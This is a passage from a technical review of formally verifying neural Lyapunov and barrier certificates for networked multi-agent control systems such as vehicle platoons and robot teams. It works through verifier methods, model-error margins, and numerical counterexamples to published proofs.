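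In the example, only the signs of x, w and y = 0.9x + 0.1w matter. Of the eight combinations, two are impossible, because y cannot be negative when x and w are both positive, or positive when both are negative. Three of the remaining six have x ≥ 0:

- If w ≥ 0, then F = 0.01x + 0.02w.
- If w ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, then F = 0.01x + 0.22|w|.
- If w ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, then F = 1.81x + 0.02|w|.

None of these can be negative, and the other three cases are their mirror images, so the inequality holds for all x and w.

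For ReLU networks this method is exact and reaches an answer given enough time, but the number of cases can make it slow. Zhou and colleagues use three-layer networks with 64 units per hidden layer, and the query evaluates the controller once and the certificates three times. This gives at least 512 ReLU units before counting the dynamics model. Many of these have a fixed sign throughout the box and need no split, but splitting the rest can still produce a very large number of cases.

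### Bound propagation and branching

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN avoids most case distinctions by replacing each undecided unit with two straight lines, one below it and one above. For a ReLU whose input y lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is u(y − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αy for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier works backwards from F to the inputs, substituting one of the two lines for each undecided unit, and obtains a linear lower bound on F. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner and easy to compute.

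Consider the part of the example with x between 0 and 1 and w between −1 and 0. There, y lies between −0.1 and 0.9, and the method gives

F ≥ 0.19x + 0.20|w| − 0.18.

The smallest value of this bound is −0.18, which is inconclusive, so the verifier halves the box. One common rule multiplies each coefficient by the width of its interval and splits the input with the larger product, here w. Halving both sides gives four boxes. The two with x ≥ 0.5 pass immediately because y is positive throughout them and F is exactly linear there.

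The box that touches the target never passes, because its bound approaches zero without reaching it. The bound is −0.09 after one halving of each side and −0.045 after two. In an example by Li and colleagues, the verifier accepts violations below 10⁻⁶. With that tolerance, this box passes after 18 halvings of each side. The tolerance is close to the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 10⁻⁶ apart near 10.

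Besides ReLU networks, this method handles sines, products and other operations, for which Li and colleagues describe linear bounds. An engineer can therefore enter known equations of motion directly. For queries in continuous time, the verifier adds the gradient of V to the computation and bounds it in the same way. The verifier processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

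Verifiers compete each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven tools, with alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT in the first three places. Marabou is not in the ranking, but NeuralSAT also searches by cases and learns from combinations that lead to dead ends. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN had also won every edition since 2021. The organisers scheduled a seventh edition for July 2026.

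A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so the scoring favoured tools that return "unknown" rather than risk a wrong answer. The ranking also reflects how many benchmarks a team entered, so it is only a rough guide to performance on control problems. A technique that the winning team added in 2025 is more relevant to certificates. It discards parts of the box that cannot contain a violation, and the team reports that this cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions.

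### A margin for the learned dynamics model

The verifier proves an inequality about the dynamics model, but the guarantee should hold for the real vehicle. Zhou and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to account for the difference between model and vehicle. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input.

Let e be a bound on the distance between the real next state and the predicted one. The values of Vᵢ at the two states then differ by at most L_V·e, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of Vᵢ. If the inequality holds for the model with a margin δ ≥ L_V·e, it holds for the real agent without the margin.

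To find e, one compares the model with the real system on a grid of inputs. Let ê be the largest error on the grid, and let Δ be the list of step sizes, with length |Δ|. No input is further than |Δ|/2 from a grid point. The error is the difference between two functions with constants L_f for the real dynamics and L_m for the model, so its own constant is at most L_f + L_m. Hence

e = ê + ½(L_f + L_m)·|Δ|.

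With ê = 0.01, L_f + L_m = 3 and |Δ| = 0.02, the error bound is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. If L_V = 2, the margin must be at least 0.08.

Such a grid needs a very large number of points even for a small neighbourhood. Suppose the query has six coordinates, for example the states of three vehicles, and each has a range of 1. Equal steps of length 0.02/√6, or about 0.0082, require 123 values per coordinate, or about 3.5 trillion points in total. At a million comparisons per second, this takes 40 days, and each comparison requires starting the real system or a trusted simulator from a chosen state.

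If the comparison includes a controller with Lipschitz constant L_π, Zhou and colleagues multiply the second term of e by 1 + L_π. With L_π = 1, this raises the error bound in the example to 0.07 and the margin to 0.14. Halving the step restores the original margin but requires 64 times as many points.

A better model structure can reduce the number of grid points needed. Over a short time step T, the next state is close to the current one, so L_f and L_m are both usually near 1 or above, even if the model is good. In one of their examples, Li and colleagues use a model of the form x + T·network(x), where x is the current state and T = 0.1. If the real dynamics are written in the same form, x cancels in the difference between the dynamics and the model. The error then has a Lipschitz constant equal to T times the sum of the constants of the two remaining functions. If that sum is also 3 and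 ê is unchanged, a grid with |Δ| = 0.2 gives the same error bound of 0.04. This grid needs only 13 values per coordinate, or about five million points in total.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the constants are obtained. Zhou and colleagues assume that L_f is known from physics. They compute upper bounds for L_m and L_V from the trained networks, using a method such as *ECLipsE* (2024). The same method can bound L_π, because the controller is also a network. The error ê is measured on the grid. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) instead estimates the agents' Lipschitz constants from finitely many samples. The largest slope in a sample can be smaller than the true constant, so such an estimate is not a proven bound without further assumptions.

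Zhou and colleagues do not report the Lipschitz constants, grid or margin used in their experiments. Their verifier found no remaining counterexamples, but it is unclear how large a model error the certificates can tolerate.

### The margin near the target

The condition with the margin cannot hold at the target, where all certificate values are zero. Without a disturbance, the inequality there becomes Vᵢ(x̃ᵢ⁺) ≤ −δ, which is impossible because Vᵢ is never negative. The inequality also fails near the target. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.08, the weighted sum of certificate values is below 0.08 whenever every value is below 0.089. No certificate can satisfy the printed theorem, because it requires the condition at every state in the operating regions, which contain the target. If the queries in the experiments produced no counterexamples, they must have differed from the printed condition near the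 target.

One solution is to omit the margin from the query and count the model error as a disturbance. The real agent then satisfies

Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ| + L_V·e, summed over j = i and all neighbours j.

The composition proof works as before, with ψD + L_V·e in place of ψD, where D is the largest disturbance. Without disturbances, the certificate values converge to the range below L_V·e/ε, which is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8 in the example. The proof still shows that the network comes close to the target, but no longer that it reaches it. Proving that it reaches the target requires a model whose error vanishes there, or a separate argument for the states around the target.

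### Keeping trajectories inside the checked region

As with a single agent, a verified local inequality no longer applies once a trajectory leaves the box. Suppose the box is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and a single agent follows x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.5d inside it and x⁺ = 2x outside. With V(x) = |x|, ε = 0.1 and ψ = 0.5, the row-sum conditions hold everywhere in the box. But from x = 1, a single disturbance of 0.4 moves the state to 1.1, then it doubles to 2.2, 4.4 and so on.

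By the threshold argument from the composition proof, agents that all start with Vᵢ ≤ c never leave their boxes if every state with Vᵢ ≤ c lies in the box of agent i and ψD ≤ εc. In the example, the box limits c to at most 1, so the argument covers disturbances only up to 0.2, and the disturbance was 0.4. Adding a model error with L_V·e = 0.08 changes the condition to ψD + 0.08 ≤ 0.1 and lowers the largest permitted disturbance to 0.04.

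A verifier cannot directly check that every state with Vᵢ ≤ c lies in the box, because it would have to check every state outside the box. Checking that Vᵢ exceeds c on the edge of the box is not enough in discrete time, since one step can jump over the edge. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem for a single agent with a condition that extends to a neighbourhood. The extended condition requires the next state of agent i to lie in its box whenever Vᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ c, Vⱼ(xⱼ) ≤ c for each neighbour j, and |dᵢ| ≤ D. With a learned model, the predicted next state must lie at least a distance e inside the box.

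Li and colleagues show how to give such a condition to alpha-beta-CROWN. They rewrite the implication as a list of alternatives: Vᵢ(xᵢ) > c, some Vⱼ(xⱼ) > c, or the next state is in the box. The verifier needs to prove only one alternative on each piece of the box. The same form can restrict the decrease condition to states below c. They recommend this restriction because the decrease condition often fails somewhere in the full box even if the certificate is valid.

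### Vector neural Lyapunov functions with an SMT solver

Verification needs no margin for error in a learned model when the equations of motion are known. In *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) study ten coupled Van der Pol oscillators, a standard nonlinear test system. Each oscillator has two state variables, so the full system has 20. The oscillators have no controller, and the neural networks serve only as certificates.

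Liu and colleagues train a Lyapunov function for each oscillator without its neighbours and then verify the functions for the coupled network. They use dReal, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which searches for numbers that satisfy a logical combination of equations and inequalities, including those with smooth functions such as tanh. If dReal finds no violation of the Lyapunov conditions, none exists, but it may report a violation when the conditions hold by only a tiny margin.

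Each oscillator has an outer level vᵢ and an inner level cᵢ. The solver must show that Vᵢ falls at at least a fixed rate whenever Vᵢ is between these levels and every other Vⱼ is at most vⱼ. Then no oscillator can be the first to cross its outer level, and all reach their inner levels in finite time. This solves the region problem without linear gains.

The condition for one oscillator still involves all its neighbours at once, so Liu and colleagues split it further. For each neighbour, the solver uses a four-variable query to find a constant gᵢⱼ that bounds the neighbour's contribution to the growth of Vᵢ. A final two-variable query checks that the oscillator's own dynamics lower Vᵢ by more than the sum of these constants. The split makes the queries small but assumes that all neighbours have their worst effect at the same time.

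Near the target, where numerical checks become unreliable, Liu and colleagues replace the neural functions with quadratic ones and apply the matrix test described earlier. They state that the test always succeeds in a small enough region. This is true for their oscillators because the coupling is a product of two state variables, so its slope vanishes at the target. In a platoon, however, the speed of the vehicle ahead enters the follower's equation with a constant slope. Shrinking the region does not weaken this coupling, so the test can fail however small the region is.

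The experiments compared two networks, one with slightly more connections than the other. Liu and colleagues started from the largest verified level sets of the isolated oscillators and multiplied all levels by a common factor, which they lowered until the coupled network passed verification. A larger factor means a larger verified region. The polynomial functions come from sum-of-squares programming.

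| Network | Lyapunov functions | Largest verified factor | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparser | Polynomial | 0.15 | not reported |
| Sparser | Neural, 2 layers of 20 | 0.27 | 5.1 hours |
| Sparser | Neural, 2 layers of 30 | 0.33 | 10.7 hours |
| Sparser | Neural, 3 layers of 10 | 0.29 | 12.9 hours |
| Denser | Polynomial | 0.09 | not reported |
| Denser | Neural, 2 layers of 20 | failed | 0.8 hours |
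| Denser | Neural, 2 layers of 30 | 0.23 | 10.0 hours |
| Denser | Neural, 3 layers of 10 | 0.21 | 9.9 hours |

The successful neural functions allowed larger factors than the polynomials in both networks. Liu and colleagues say that current SMT solvers cannot check all 20 dimensions at once. The verified region is still small. If the level sets scaled like those of a quadratic function, a factor of 0.33 would reduce the area for each oscillator to a third and the volume in 20 dimensions to about 1/65,000. The couplings were also weak, with coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1.

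The running times come from a 32-core machine and include the repeated checks needed to find the factor. A faster verifier might shorten them. *Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* takes a step towards one by extending alpha-beta-CROWN to continuous-time Lyapunov conditions, for which earlier work relied on SMT solvers.

### Graph neural networks and incremental stability

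Sampling with Lipschitz bounds can also replace the verifier. Basu, Anand and Jagtap (2025), in *Scalable Formal Verification of Incremental Stability in Large-Scale Systems*, use it to verify incremental stability, meaning that any two trajectories with the same inputs converge to each other. The agents' equations are unknown, but the connections between agents are known and one can run the system from any state.

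The certificate is a graph neural network, which applies the same weights at every agent to that agent's state and its neighbours' states. Basu and colleagues cover the local state space with balls of radius r and test the conditions at the centres. If every condition holds there with a margin η, and L is the largest Lipschitz constant of the conditions, the conditions hold everywhere when

√2·L·r ≤ η.

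The factor √2 appears because each of the two trajectories can be a distance r from its sample.

The first example is a ring of rooms that exchange heat. The certificate is trained for ten rooms and fine-tuned for rings of up to 1,000. Training and verification took 45 minutes for ten rooms, and fine-tuning added 20 minutes. A second example, with two state variables per agent, took two hours, plus 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

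The printed numbers for the rooms fail the test, because with L = 1.25 and r = 0.0002 the left side is about 0.00035, which exceeds the margin of 0.0003. A radius of 0.00016 would be small enough, but the number of samples is a bigger problem. Checking one room and its two neighbours along two trajectories involves six coordinates, each with a range of 20. Even at the printed radius, this requires at least 50,000 values per coordinate, or more than 10²⁸ combinations, which is too many for any computer to evaluate in 45 minutes.

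The local condition also depends on rooms two places away, because it involves the next states of the room's neighbours, but the query includes only the room and its immediate neighbours. The test excludes pairs of identical samples, so it does not cover two trajectories that are closest to the same sample. It could not include these pairs with a positive margin, for the same reason that the margin of Zhou and colleagues fails at the target. The experiments are therefore not a formal verification, even though the simulated trajectories converge.

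The rooms can nevertheless have the property, and the row-sum rule proves it by hand. Let φ be the heat exchange with each neighbouring room and θ > 0 the exchange with the outside, and suppose 2φ + θ ≤ 1. If Dᵢ is the temperature difference in room i between two trajectories, then

|Dᵢ⁺| ≤ (1 − 2φ − θ)|Dᵢ| + φ|Dᵢ₋₁| + φ|Dᵢ₊₁|.

The gains sum to 1 − θ, so after each step the largest difference is at most 1 − θ times its previous value, however many rooms there are.

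Bounding a function over whole boxes avoids the need for a huge number of samples. *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis* uses this approach for a closely related property in a quadrotor model with ten state variables. It computes interval bounds on a matrix derived from the dynamics and the certificate, then checks 1,024 (2¹⁰) corners, which is enough to cover an entire ten-dimensional box. Training the controller and certificate and verifying the region took less than ten minutes. But the quadrotor is a single agent, and a network would still need a composition rule to combine such checks.

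## Safety certificates when neighbours change

The stability certificates described so far give each agent a function of its own state. A robot's barrier function for collision avoidance must also take other robots' states as inputs, because whether two robots are about to collide depends on the states of both. Robots also gain and lose neighbours as they move, whereas a vehicle in a platoon keeps the same ones.

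### Barriers that depend on several agents

For the platoon, one can write such a barrier by hand. Let s be the follower's spacing, v its speed and w the speed of the vehicle ahead, and suppose that both vehicles can brake at up to 5 m/s². The function

h = s − 5 − (v² − w²)/10

is the spacing beyond 5 m that remains if both vehicles brake fully until they stop. If the spacing starts at 5 m or more and h stays non-negative, the spacing never falls below 5 m. It can only shrink while v exceeds w, and then h ≥ 0 implies s > 5.

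In continuous time, the barrier condition is ḣ ≥ −αh for some α > 0. Here

ḣ = (w − v) − (v·u − w·a)/5,

where u is the follower's acceleration and a that of the vehicle ahead. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s and the follower holds its speed. Then ḣ is 0 if the vehicle ahead also holds its speed, but −20 if that vehicle brakes fully. The follower's condition thus depends on a, which the controller of the vehicle ahead may compute from the state of the vehicle in front of it. A check on one vehicle now involves three.

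This is the two-hop problem, in which the check needs information about the neighbours' neighbours. *A Distributed Framework for Data-Driven Safe Coordination in Leader-Follower Networks* (2026) describes the same dependence for robots that must stay within communication range of each other. The string-stability query in the previous section did not have this problem because Vᵢ depended only on the state of agent i.

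Even when a barrier is a function of the agent's own state, its derivatives can still depend on the neighbour's acceleration. With h = s − 5, for example, the second derivative is a − u, where a is the neighbour's acceleration. *Collaborative Safety-Critical Control for Dynamically Coupled Networked Systems* (2023) derives this result for general coupled networks.

Treating a as an unknown between −5 and 5 m/s² keeps the check small. Full braking by the follower then always works, since u = −5 gives ḣ = w(1 + a/5) ≥ 0, but the follower needs a longer gap. With α = 1 and both vehicles at 20 m/s, the follower may hold its speed only if h is at least 20, which means a spacing of at least 25 m. If the vehicle ahead were known not to brake, 5 m would be enough.

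### Decentralised neural barriers

In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained barriers and controllers together for teams of robots. Each barrier hᵢ takes as input the states of robot i and all robots within an observation radius. If every hᵢ satisfies the barrier conditions and starts non-negative, no robot enters a dangerous state.

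The derivative of hᵢ depends on the motion of the observed robots, which has no explicit formula. Qin and colleagues estimate the derivative during training from the change in hᵢ between two simulation steps. To handle a varying number of neighbours, their network applies the same layer to each neighbour and keeps only the largest value of each feature across neighbours (max pooling).

Training used eight robots, and tests used up to 1,024 in an area enlarged to keep the density similar. Collision rates stayed low but did not reach zero. According to the paper, the certificate's conditions can fail at new states even if they hold at every training sample.

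Max pooling can also make the barrier jump. Suppose a feature is 0.2 for the current neighbours and 0.9 for a robot that has just come into range. The pooled value jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, and hᵢ might drop from 0.3 to −0.1. A condition on the derivative does not prevent this, because hᵢ has no derivative at that moment.

### Graph barriers for any number of agents

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) addresses these jumps. It represents the team as a graph whose edges connect robots within a sensing radius R of each other, and it uses the same barrier h for every robot's neighbourhood. The earlier version, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), guaranteed safety only for a given number of robots.

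The newer definition adds two conditions. A neighbour at distance R or more must not affect the value of h, and the derivative of h with respect to that neighbour's state must be zero. One way to satisfy both is to multiply each neighbour's contribution by a weight such as

(1 − d²/R²)² for d < R, and 0 otherwise,

where d is the distance to the neighbour. The weight and its slope are both zero at d = R, so a new neighbour gains influence gradually.

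The theorem holds for any number of robots. If h satisfies the derivative condition for every robot, with the neighbours' motion and controllers included, and no two robots collide while all barrier values are non-negative, then a team that starts with non-negative values stays safe.

The printed proof contains an error that does not affect the result. It sets the derivative of h to zero at the moment when a neighbour enters or leaves, but the derivative is usually not zero, because the other neighbours are still moving. The proof only requires the derivative to be the same just before and just after the change, and it is, because the neighbour at distance R contributes nothing.

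The argument has a more serious gap for obstacles. The robots detect obstacles by LiDAR, and the proof treats each point that a ray hits as a neighbour that moves continuously. But when a ray moves past the corner of an obstacle, the point it hits can jump from far away to well inside the sensing radius, which the two conditions at distance R do not cover.

### From the theorem to the trained network

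The theorem applies only to a function that satisfies its conditions everywhere. Zhang, So and colleagues trained a candidate but did not verify it, and they call formal verification of the network difficult, if not impossible. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) list this barrier and the one by Qin and colleagues among those that lack formal verification.

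The trained network satisfies the conditions at distance R only approximately, because it weights neighbours by a softmax, which divides positive numbers by their sum and so never gives a weight of exactly zero. In the experiments, the weights approached zero near distance R. Before the division, multiplying the positive numbers by a cutoff like the one above would remove the remaining jump.

The size of the query is a bigger problem. In the experiments, R is 0.5 and robots must stay 0.1 apart, so in the plane more than 80 neighbours fit within range. The neighbours' controllers respond to robots up to 1 from the centre, and more than 300 robots fit within that distance. With four state variables each, a full two-hop query would have more than 1,200 inputs, compared with five in the platoon query of the previous section. This number does not grow with the size of the team, but it makes a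 direct check impractical. A check that allows only a few robots nearby would be smaller, but it would also require a proof that no denser crowd can form.

Training also needs examples of safe states, and a collision-free state may still be unsafe. A fast robot may be too close to another to stop in time, and no valid barrier can be positive in such a state. Zhang, So and colleagues therefore label a state safe only if the current controller avoids collisions for the next T steps. For robots controlled by acceleration, they use 32 steps, or 0.96 seconds. With a horizon of four steps, some unsafe states were labelled safe, which lowered the share of safe robots.

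Training used eight robots, and tests used up to 1,024. For some robot models, the test area was a square of side 8, compared with 4 in training, so 1,024 robots were packed 32 times as densely as the original eight. A robot at a random position then has about 12 others within range, up from fewer than one in training. Over 80 per cent of robots avoided collisions in tests with more than 1,000, so up to about 200 of 1,024 collided. In a separate test, six real drones exchanged positions in 32 trials without a collision.

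These rates are not comparable with those of Qin and colleagues, who average safety over time. If every robot spent 1 per cent of a run in collision, Qin and colleagues would report a safety rate of 99 per cent, while Zhang, So and colleagues would report zero because they count only robots that never collide.

Robots that stay safe do not always reach their goals. Fewer robots arrived in denser tests, which Zhang, So and colleagues attribute partly to deadlocks, where robots block each other. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses this controller but leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests because of known deadlocks.

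### The cooperative reach-while-avoid certificate

In their 2026 work, Zhou and colleagues aim to prove both that agents reach their goals and that they avoid unsafe states. Each agent has a Lyapunov function Vᵢ of its own state and a barrier hᵢ of its neighbourhood. A mask Aᵢⱼ(x) equals 1 if j is agent i itself or currently one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise. An agent's neighbours are the closest agents within its sensing radius, up to a fixed number. The conditions are

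V̇ᵢ ≤ Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(x) Vⱼ,

ḣᵢ ≥ Σⱼ Υᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(x) hⱼ.

The matrix Λ must pass the Metzler and Hurwitz test described earlier. The matrix Υ only needs non-negative entries off the diagonal.

The stability argument still holds when neighbours change. The Vⱼ are never negative, so a mask entry of zero removes a non-negative term from the upper bound on V̇ᵢ. The bound without the mask therefore still holds, and the weighted sum of the Vᵢ decays as before.

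For safety, suppose that all barrier values start positive and change continuously. While the neighbours' values are non-negative, their terms can only raise the lower bound on ḣᵢ. Hence ḣᵢ ≥ Υᵢᵢhᵢ, which gives

hᵢ(t) ≥ hᵢ(0)·exp(Υᵢᵢt) > 0.

No agent's value can be the first to reach zero, so all values stay positive. A comparison with a linear system extends the argument to values that start at zero.

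The argument also shows that the neighbours' terms are unnecessary for safety. Suppose Υᵢᵢ = −1 and the entry for one neighbour is 0.5. If hᵢ is 0.2 and the neighbour's value is 1, the condition requires hᵢ to rise at a rate of at least 0.3. Without the neighbour's term, hᵢ could fall at a rate of 0.2 and still never reach zero. The neighbours' terms make the Lyapunov inequality easier to satisfy, but they make the barrier inequality harder to satisfy except where a neighbour's value is already negative.

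### Simulations of four robots and a platoon

Zhou and colleagues simulated one leader robot and three followers that had to keep a triangular formation and pass three round obstacles. The robots reached their goals without collisions. Valid certificates were hard to obtain with the non-cooperative method, which gives each agent its own certificate without the coupling terms. The smallest distance to an obstacle was 0.27 m with graph neural networks and 0.11 m with ordinary fully connected networks.

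The platoon had one leading vehicle and three followers. Its original controller was trained with reinforcement learning. Tracking error is the root mean square difference between actual and desired speed, and time-to-collision is the time until the vehicles would collide if they kept their current speeds.

| Controller | Tracking error | Average time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.384 | 27.38 |
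| Non-cooperative | 0.435 | 24.02 |
| Cooperative | 0.429 | 27.88 |

The cooperative controller raised the average time-to-collision by 2 per cent and the tracking error by 12 per cent compared with the original controller. Compared with the non-cooperative one, it raised the average time-to-collision by 16 per cent and lowered the error by only 1 per cent. The average is a poor measure of the most dangerous moment, since a vehicle whose time-to-collision alternates between 54 and 1 still averages 27.5.

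Zhou and colleagues report verification times only for platoons, where each vehicle's neighbours stay the same, so the verified cases do not include changing neighbours. The robot results show how a trained controller behaved in simulation.

### Neighbours' motion in the local query

The printed barrier inequality includes only the change in hᵢ due to agent i's own motion. In the platoon example, it therefore omits the term w·a/5. When a follower is 5 m behind another vehicle and both travel at 20 m/s, h = 0 and the reduced condition allows the follower to hold its speed. If the vehicle ahead then brakes fully, h becomes negative at once and the spacing falls below 5 m. The safety proof uses the full derivative, so the printed condition does not support it.

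For the verifier, Zhou and colleagues replace the derivative with the change in hᵢ over one time step. Their notation for this step covers the next state of the whole neighbourhood, which would include the neighbours' missing motion. But they describe each query as encoding a single agent's controller, which is not enough to compute the neighbours' next states. The right-hand side also depends on agents two hops away, because each hⱼ takes the states of agent j's neighbours as inputs.

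The margin for discretisation error has a similar gap. The theorem bases it on the maximum speed at which agent i's own state can change, while the proof combines the maximum speeds of the whole neighbourhood. If an agent has three neighbours and all four have the same maximum speed, the proof needs twice the margin stated in the theorem. The margin for the learned dynamics model covers only errors measured at grid points. Their 2025 work on string stability added an allowance for errors between those points.

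A corrected query could include the neighbours' controllers and those neighbours' own neighbours. Or it could treat the neighbours' inputs as unknown within their limits, as in the platoon example, but this would require larger distances between agents. The hⱼ terms on the right can be dropped, since ḣᵢ ≥ Υᵢᵢhᵢ is sufficient.

### Neighbours that enter the sensing range

If an agent has fewer neighbours than its barrier has slots, Zhou and colleagues fill the empty slots with a constant vector. They do not require hᵢ to stay the same when a real neighbour replaces the constant. For instance, hᵢ could be 1 with an empty slot and −0.3 with a robot at the edge of the sensing range. The agent would then leave its safe set when that robot came into range, even if the inequality held at all other times.

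The two conditions in *GCBF+* would close this gap. They also imply that the sensing radius must be large enough, because a newly detected robot has no effect on the barrier at first. Two robots approaching head-on, each moving at speed v and able to brake at rate b, need a total distance of v²/b to stop. At 1 m/s and 2 m/s², this is 0.5 m, in addition to the required separation.

### One controller for both inequalities

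An agent's controller must satisfy the Lyapunov and barrier inequalities with the same input. The definitions of Zhou and colleagues allow a different input for each inequality. Their verification query is stricter because it uses the trained controller in both inequalities. A successful check would therefore prove that one controller satisfies both, provided the query also includes the controller's input limits.

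However, the printed conditions cannot all hold if hᵢ is continuous. They require hᵢ to be at least a small positive number everywhere outside the unsafe set and negative everywhere inside it, and a continuous function cannot jump between these values at the boundary. Imposing neither requirement in a thin band around the unsafe set solves this.

A thin band is not enough for vehicles controlled by acceleration. In the earlier example with a spacing of 5.5 m, the state is outside the unsafe set, so a thin band would require the barrier to be positive there, even though no acceleration can keep the next spacing above the 5 m limit. The barrier must be negative at such states, which is why the safe labels in *GCBF+* depend on future collisions.

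Round obstacles create another conflict, because the stability theorem guarantees convergence from every starting state. Suppose a robot's input is its velocity and all other robots have reached their targets. Its V must then fall everywhere except at its own target. V therefore has a nonzero gradient away from the target, so its largest value over the obstacle occurs at a point on the edge, where V rises in the direction straight out of the obstacle. A velocity that does not point into the obstacle cannot lower V there.

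Dropping the Lyapunov inequality inside the obstacle allows V to have a peak there, but V must still have a saddle point, like a mountain pass, somewhere outside the obstacle. The slope is zero at that point, so V cannot fall there. The four-robot simulation contains three such obstacles, so no smooth certificate can give the global guarantee for it. A guarantee for a smaller set of starting states is still possible.

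### Small-gain conditions for safety

Small-gain theorems for safety also combine barriers from different agents. They use input-to-state safety, which means that the size of a disturbance limits how far it can push the state out of the safe set. *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems* (Lyu, Xu and Hong, 2020) proposes such a theorem for two coupled subsystems with barriers h₁ and h₂. The condition on h₁ applies only where h₁ ≤ −φ₁(|h₂|), with φ₁ a gain function, and the condition on h₂ is similar.

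The absolute value causes an error. If the second subsystem is far inside its safe set, |h₂| is large and the first subsystem's condition does not apply near h₁ = 0. This happens in their own example, which without disturbances has

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − 0.24x₂·sin(x₁ − x₂),

with h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. The gains multiply to 0.6144, so the theorem declares the set where both states are non-negative safe. But at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 4, the equation gives ẋ₁ ≈ −0.73, and x₁ becomes negative.

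Lyu, Xu and Hong (2022), in *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification under High-Relative-Degree Constraints*, use h₂ with its sign, which avoids the error. In the simplest linear case without disturbances, their conditions are

ḣ₁ ≥ −a₁h₁ + b₁h₂ and ḣ₂ ≥ −a₂h₂ + b₂h₁,

with positive constants. These are the barrier inequalities of Zhou and colleagues for two agents that are always neighbours. As shown above, positive b₁ and b₂ are enough to keep both values non-negative.

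The small-gain condition, b₁b₂ < a₁a₂, also guarantees recovery from violations. Suppose a₁ = a₂ = 1 and both values start at −0.2. With b₁ = b₂ = 0.5, the lower bound on both values rises towards zero as −0.2e⁻⁰·⁵ᵗ. With b₁ = b₂ = 2, it falls as −0.2eᵗ, so the inequalities no longer guarantee recovery. Zhou and colleagues do not require Υ to satisfy this condition, so their theorem covers only agents that start safe.

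The 2022 theorem also handles constraints that the input affects only after several integrations. For the spacing s of a vehicle controlled by acceleration, it uses η₀ = s − 5 and η₁ = η̇₀ + αη₀, which must both be non-negative at the start. With α = 1, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 5.5 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s, has η₁ = −9.5, so the theorem correctly excludes this state from the safe set.

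Lyu and colleagues apply the theorem to two inverted pendulums on carts connected by a spring. Each barrier depends on the state of only one subsystem. *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Functions for Interconnected Control Systems* (2020) combines such barriers for any number of subsystems. The distance between two moving robots depends on both robots' states, so these theorems do not directly cover collisions between them.

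## Reusing a certificate in another network with the same local structure

A verified local inequality depends only on functions and ranges of numbers, not on the agent's position in the network. If vehicle 3 of one platoon and vehicle 40 of another have the same dynamics, controller and certificate, and the vehicles they react to have the same certificates, their inequalities are the same formula and one proof covers both. It is harder to define exactly when two inequalities are the same. Four papers on neural certificates state conditions for this, but the conditions differ in ways that determine whether the proof really covers both agents.

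### What has to match

For an agent i with one neighbour j, the row-sum inequality is

Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ γᵢᵢVᵢ(xᵢ) + γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the left side depends on the agent's dynamics, controller and certificate. The right side adds the neighbour's certificate, the gains and the factor ψ. The verified ranges are the operating regions of both agents and the bound on the disturbance. If all of these recur in another network, the proof applies there too.

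Some of the quantities in the proof may differ in one direction without invalidating it. If the neighbour's actual certificate is larger than the one in the proof, the right side of the inequality grows and the inequality still holds. It also holds for smaller disturbances, but not necessarily for larger ones. If a platoon's certificate covers disturbances up to 0.2, the proof does not cover a second platoon of identical vehicles on a windier road with disturbances up to 0.3.

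The role of each neighbour is easy to overlook. Consider three agents with one state each:

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.05x₃

x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂

x₃⁺ = 0.5x₃ + 0.2x₁

With V₁ = |x₁|, V₂ = 10|x₂| and V₃ = |x₃|, the gains for agents 1, 2 and 3 sum to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.7, so the network is stable. If agents 2 and 3 swap places in the first equation, agent 1 still has the same two neighbours and still combines a strong input with a weak one, but agent 3 now acts through the coefficient 2. Agents 1 and 3 then amplify each other's errors, which grow by about 13 per cent per step. All the published conditions compare sets of neighbours without identifying which neighbour is the strong one, so the theorems hold only if one reads those sets as ordered lists.

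### Which composition rules allow local reuse

Matching inequalities agent by agent proves something about the new network only if the composition rule can also be checked one agent at a time. The row-sum rule can, because each new agent copies a row of gains that sums to at most 1 − ε, so every row of the new network satisfies the rule. The new agents also copy ε, ψ and the bounds α₁ and α₂, so these stay the same for every network size, as sISS requires. The simplified maximum rule of Zhang and colleagues can also be checked this way, because it limits each gain function separately.

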